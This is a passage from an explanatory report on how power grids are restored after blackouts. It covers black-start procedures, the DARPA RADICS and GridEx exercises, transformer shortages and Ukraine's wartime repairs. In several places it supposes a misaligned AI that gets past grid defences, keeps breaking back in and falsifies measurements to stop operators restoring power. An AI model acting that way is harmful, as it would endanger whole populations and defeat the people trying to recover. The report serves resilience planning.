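Power companies may benefit most from using AI tools on the computers that lead to the OT, such as firewalls and remote-access servers. These run more common software than the OT does, and staff can usually patch them without shutting down a generator. Manufacturers can also use AI to find flaws in new relays and controllers before selling them, but grids would benefit only gradually, as companies replace equipment they may have expected to keep for decades.

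## How fast can a damaged grid be restored?

Operators can usually restore a whole country's grid in a day or two if their equipment survives. Restoration could take weeks if an attacker kept undoing the work, and a region could be short of power for years if it lost many large transformers and had no spares. To cause a long blackout, a misaligned AI would therefore have to get past the grid's defences and then prevent operators from restoring power quickly.

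### From a dead grid to a working one

Operators follow roughly the same steps after any total blackout, though some of the steps overlap:

| Step | What staff do | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the damage | Read the SCADA measurements and send crews to check equipment | Trustworthy measurements, vehicles, phones or radios |
| Switch by hand | Isolate damaged equipment and open breakers, so that the first generator doesn't have to supply everything at once | Crews who know the sites, charged substation batteries |
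| Black start | Start a plant that needs no outside power and energise a line to the next one | Water or fuel, trained plant operators |
| Build islands | Add generators and customers in small, matched steps | Constant contact between plants and the control room |
| Join islands | Match their frequency and voltage, then close a breaker between them | Accurate instruments where they meet |
| Serve priority loads | Supply other power stations and nuclear cooling first, then services such as telecoms, water works and hospitals | An agreed list, and control over which areas reconnect |

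When a substation loses power, its breakers and relays run on batteries, which often last 8 to 12 hours. After that, crews may have to bring a generator before they can operate the site normally. Many mobile phone masts fail sooner, so grid companies need their own radios or satellite phones.

Joining two islands takes precise timing. If one runs at 50.0 Hz and the other at 50.1, their voltages line up once every 10 seconds. Suppose operators accept a mismatch of up to 10 degrees either way, out of the 360 degrees in a full cycle. They can then close the breaker only during this part of each 10 seconds:

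10 seconds × 20 / 360 = 0.56 seconds

An automatic device normally checks for this moment. If staff suspect that an intruder has changed its settings, they have to stop and test it first.

Customers also draw more power than usual when they are first reconnected, because their heaters and refrigerators all start together. If a district that normally needs 50 MW draws 100 MW, the frequency of the 500 MW island in the earlier black-start example would fall at 1.25 Hz per second instead of 0.625. Operators therefore reconnect small blocks and let the frequency settle before adding the next one.

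By the end of 2026, Britain's system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand within five days.

### When the attack doesn't end

A storm damages equipment and moves on, so crews can make repairs without new faults appearing. Power companies in other regions can also send workers. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, about 67,000 workers from across the United States and Canada helped restore power. An attacker, by contrast, can damage the same equipment again or falsify the measurements that crews rely on. If the attacker threatens several regions at once, neighbouring companies may keep their crews at home.

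*Ukraine's Energy Sector in December 2025* (Riabtsev, 2026) describes Russian strikes every 7 to 10 days that moved from one region of Ukraine to the next. Each region had some time to recover, but the country as a whole never finished its repairs.

An intruder who stays in a grid's control system can also prolong the work. Crews can bypass the computers by operating breakers by hand, but they need more people the longer this goes on. Suppose a company has 200 substations and 50 crews. Each crew could visit four substations in a day and switch them. If the company couldn't trust its remote controls for weeks, it might need someone at every substation around the clock:

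200 substations × 168 hours a week / 40 hours per worker = 840 workers

To restore remote control, the company would have to find out what the intruder had changed and reload clean copies of the software. At the smaller Polish plant that hackers attacked in December 2025, staff had usable backups and the intruders left the same morning. An AI that kept breaking back in could make the company repeat this work, unless the company first closed every route into the network.

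### Restarting a grid under attack

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this kind of restoration in a programme called RADICS, which it started in 2016 to make black starts possible during a cyberattack (DARPA 2021). The goal was to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider. Though ambitious, that goal would still allow a blackout as long as the one in van der Merwe's catastrophic scenario.

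The largest trial ran from 1 to 7 November 2018 on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island, New York. According to Defense One (2018), the scenario was a cyberattack that had cut off the country's power for weeks. Operators had to route electricity, substation by substation, from a working utility to a site without power. Researchers helped them keep the working utility free of malware.

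E&E News' *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* reports that DARPA tested seven research projects on live 13.2-kilovolt lines. A participant quoted by Sophos, a security company, describes 18 substations, two utilities with their own command centres, and two sources of generation that had to be synchronised.

The organisers kept attacking while the crews worked. One attack tripped the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations, and the crews had to start over, as Newman (2018) reported in Wired. On a small grid, at least, a single successful intrusion can undo the crews' progress.

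False information can also delay a restart. Law in Action's *The Nightmare of Keeping the Lights On*, which reposts part of a DARPA announcement, explains that an area may stay dark because nobody realises it needs power. RADICS researchers built tools that check the state of the grid independently. According to T&D World, an association of rural electricity cooperatives tried out one such system, which combines sensors with network monitoring and keeps working when the grid and its communications are down.

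These trials are the best available evidence on restarting a grid against an active opponent, because nobody has had to do it in a real attack without power, phones or the internet. But they used only 18 substations, far fewer than a region has, and ran at 13.2 kilovolts, a distribution voltage rather than a transmission voltage. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, told E&E News that he pushed the tools until he found their limits, so the setbacks don't show that a real restart would fail.

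The Department of Energy now runs a successor, Liberty Eclipse, for power companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid* describes it as an annual exercise that first ran at full scale in 2022. Its scenarios range from clumsy intruders to stealthy ones who try to cause specific physical effects. The designers use techniques that human attackers are known to use, so the exercise may not prepare staff for an AI that works much faster.

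### What GridEx tests

GridEx, an exercise that NERC's information-sharing centre holds every two years, involves far more organisations but no live grid. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. They worked through a simulated, coordinated attack by a hostile state. Utility Dive reports that in one scenario, several drones targeted a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear power station.

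NERC published its findings in March 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* summarises three recommendations:

- The regional coordinators who oversee the grid and the council that represents the industry to the government should make sure they can keep communicating in a large emergency.
- Military bases and power companies should agree on what electricity the bases' most important facilities need.
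- Governments should tell companies what technology they may legally use against drones, and what help they can expect.

The first recommendation matters most for restoration because staff at distant plants and control rooms must communicate to rebuild a grid together. An earlier exercise, GridEx VI, raised a similar problem. According to Utility Dive, Brandon Wales, then a senior CISA official, said afterwards that operators had backup communications but needed to know the minimum each location required to restore power.

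GridEx helps find gaps in plans, but it can't show how long a restoration would take, because participants don't have to restart a power station or wait for a new transformer.

### Why a new transformer takes years

American buyers waited months for a transformer in 2020. By June 2024 the wait was two to four years, and one US factory quoted five years, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, which advises the president on infrastructure.

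Waits for new transformers have stayed long. A survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025 found an average wait of 128 weeks, or about 30 months, for large power transformers, according to Power Magazine. By early 2026 the wait for generator step-up transformers, which connect power stations to transmission lines, had passed 160 weeks, or just over three years, according to ColoradoBiz. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) cites a PwC estimate of up to four years for high-capacity units.

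The main reason is that demand has grown faster than factories can expand. Since 2019, American demand has risen 116% for substation power transformers and 274% for generator step-up units. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand in 2025. Data centres, including those built for AI, are buying a growing share of electrical equipment.

Building more factories takes years too. An executive at the manufacturer Hitachi Energy told pv magazine that the machinery for a transformer factory can take two to four years to arrive (*Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck*, 2026). Transformers often need custom designs, and engineers need time to learn how to produce them. Manufacturers also have to secure a special steel for the cores.

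After a major attack, the first few replacement transformers could arrive much sooner than ordinary orders do today. Buyers waited only months in 2020, so most of today's wait is probably time in the queue. A government could move the damaged region to the front of the queue, or divert transformers that factories were already building for other customers. That would work for ten transformers, but if an attack destroyed hundreds, the factories' total output would limit how quickly they could be replaced.

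### Spares and emergency transformers

Power companies keep some spare transformers and have agreements to share them. Under the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which American companies set up in 2006, members must sell spares to one another if a terrorist attack destroys a substation and the president declares an emergency. An AI's attack might not clearly qualify, especially if nobody knew who was responsible, but companies could still share voluntarily.

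A spare transformer also has to suit the site, because transformers differ in voltage and design. It then has to be transported there, and a large one can weigh 200 tonnes or more and need a special railway wagon. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security tested an emergency transformer made of three smaller units that lorries could carry. Crews moved it from St Louis to Houston and had it running within a week.

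Outsiders can't judge whether the United States has enough spares, because companies keep most details of their stocks secret. NERC's *GridEx II After-Action Report* (2014) advised companies to consider participating more in the sharing programmes.

A simple planning example shows how much spares could help during a long campaign. The relationship is the same as for damaged sites in Ukraine:

units out of service = units lost per month × months to replace each

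Suppose an attacker destroys five large transformers a month:

- With a 30-month wait for new ones: 5 × 30 = 150 out of service
- With spares that crews can install in two months: 5 × 2 = 10 out of service

These numbers are illustrative, and the second result holds only while the spares last. A stock of 40 would cover the first eight months of losses. Once the spares ran out, the number out of service would rise by five a month. It would level off at 110 after 30 months, when the factory began to deliver the first replacements.

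Destroying five large transformers a month for years would look more like a war than a cyberattack. A single attack is less worrying, because 40 suitable spares could replace 40 lost transformers. Losing a transformer also doesn't always cause an outage, as the shooting at the Metcalf substation showed.

### Ukraine's repairs

Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2025) announced in October that companies had restored more than 10 GW of generating capacity before the winter. Over the next five months Russia damaged almost that much capacity.

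According to Kyiv Post's *Let There Be Light*, Ukrainian repair crews made quick emergency repairs after each strike, took equipment from other power stations and searched Europe for transformers and turbines. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) reported that they reconnected 3.1 million consumers in February 2026.

The Kyiv Independent later reported that more than 14,000 workers had restored 85% of generation at thermal power stations and 66% at hydroelectric ones. But it put the overall recovery at nearly half of the lost capacity. The difference may be because combined heat and power plants were repaired more slowly.

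Neighbouring countries supplied some of the missing electricity. Green Deal Ukraina (2026) reports that Ukraine's import limit rose from 2.1 to 2.3 GW in December 2025 and to 2.45 GW in January. Importing at the January limit would have covered only about a third of the 7 GW gap between Ukraine's peak demand and what its power stations could generate that month. Actual imports in January averaged 1.2 GW, based on the total of 894 gigawatt-hours reported in Devdiscourse's *Ukraine's electricity imports jump 40% to record 894 gigawatt hours in January*.

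In December, Ukraine used an average of 37.4% of its available capacity for importing electricity, and never more than 78.4%, according to DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank. Price limits in Ukraine's electricity market and damaged lines inside the country may have held imports down.

Small generators helped keep essential services running but could not replace large power stations. The ministry was adding gas-fired units of 9 and 18 MW in Kyiv, but filling a 7 GW gap would take almost 400 of the larger ones. Ukrinform's *Ukraine receives backup power equipment from partners totaling over 145 MW* describes donations that include 140 generators and 60 transformers from Japan. The 145 MW in the headline is about 2% of the gap. Still, hundreds of small generators are harder to destroy than a few large power stations.

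Donated equipment doesn't help until somebody connects it. In *As Ukrainians freeze, donated energy equipment sits unused*, Culverwell (2026) found that some generating equipment had stood idle for years. A small power plant needs a site, a fuel supply, a grid connection and trained staff, and in Ukraine it also needs protection from drones.

By January 2026 a shortage of spare parts was also limiting repairs. Energy companies reported that they had no power transformers left in stock, according to *Request for help from the embassy January 2026* (2026). The document is an appeal for aid, which gives its writers a reason to stress shortages, but conditions in Kyiv support it. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy did not expect heating to return soon in one district, although 64 crews were restoring electricity across the city that day. The grid operator had to cut power to entire districts for dozens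 of hours at a time. Crews kept the national grid running, but they could not repair power stations as fast as Russia damaged them.
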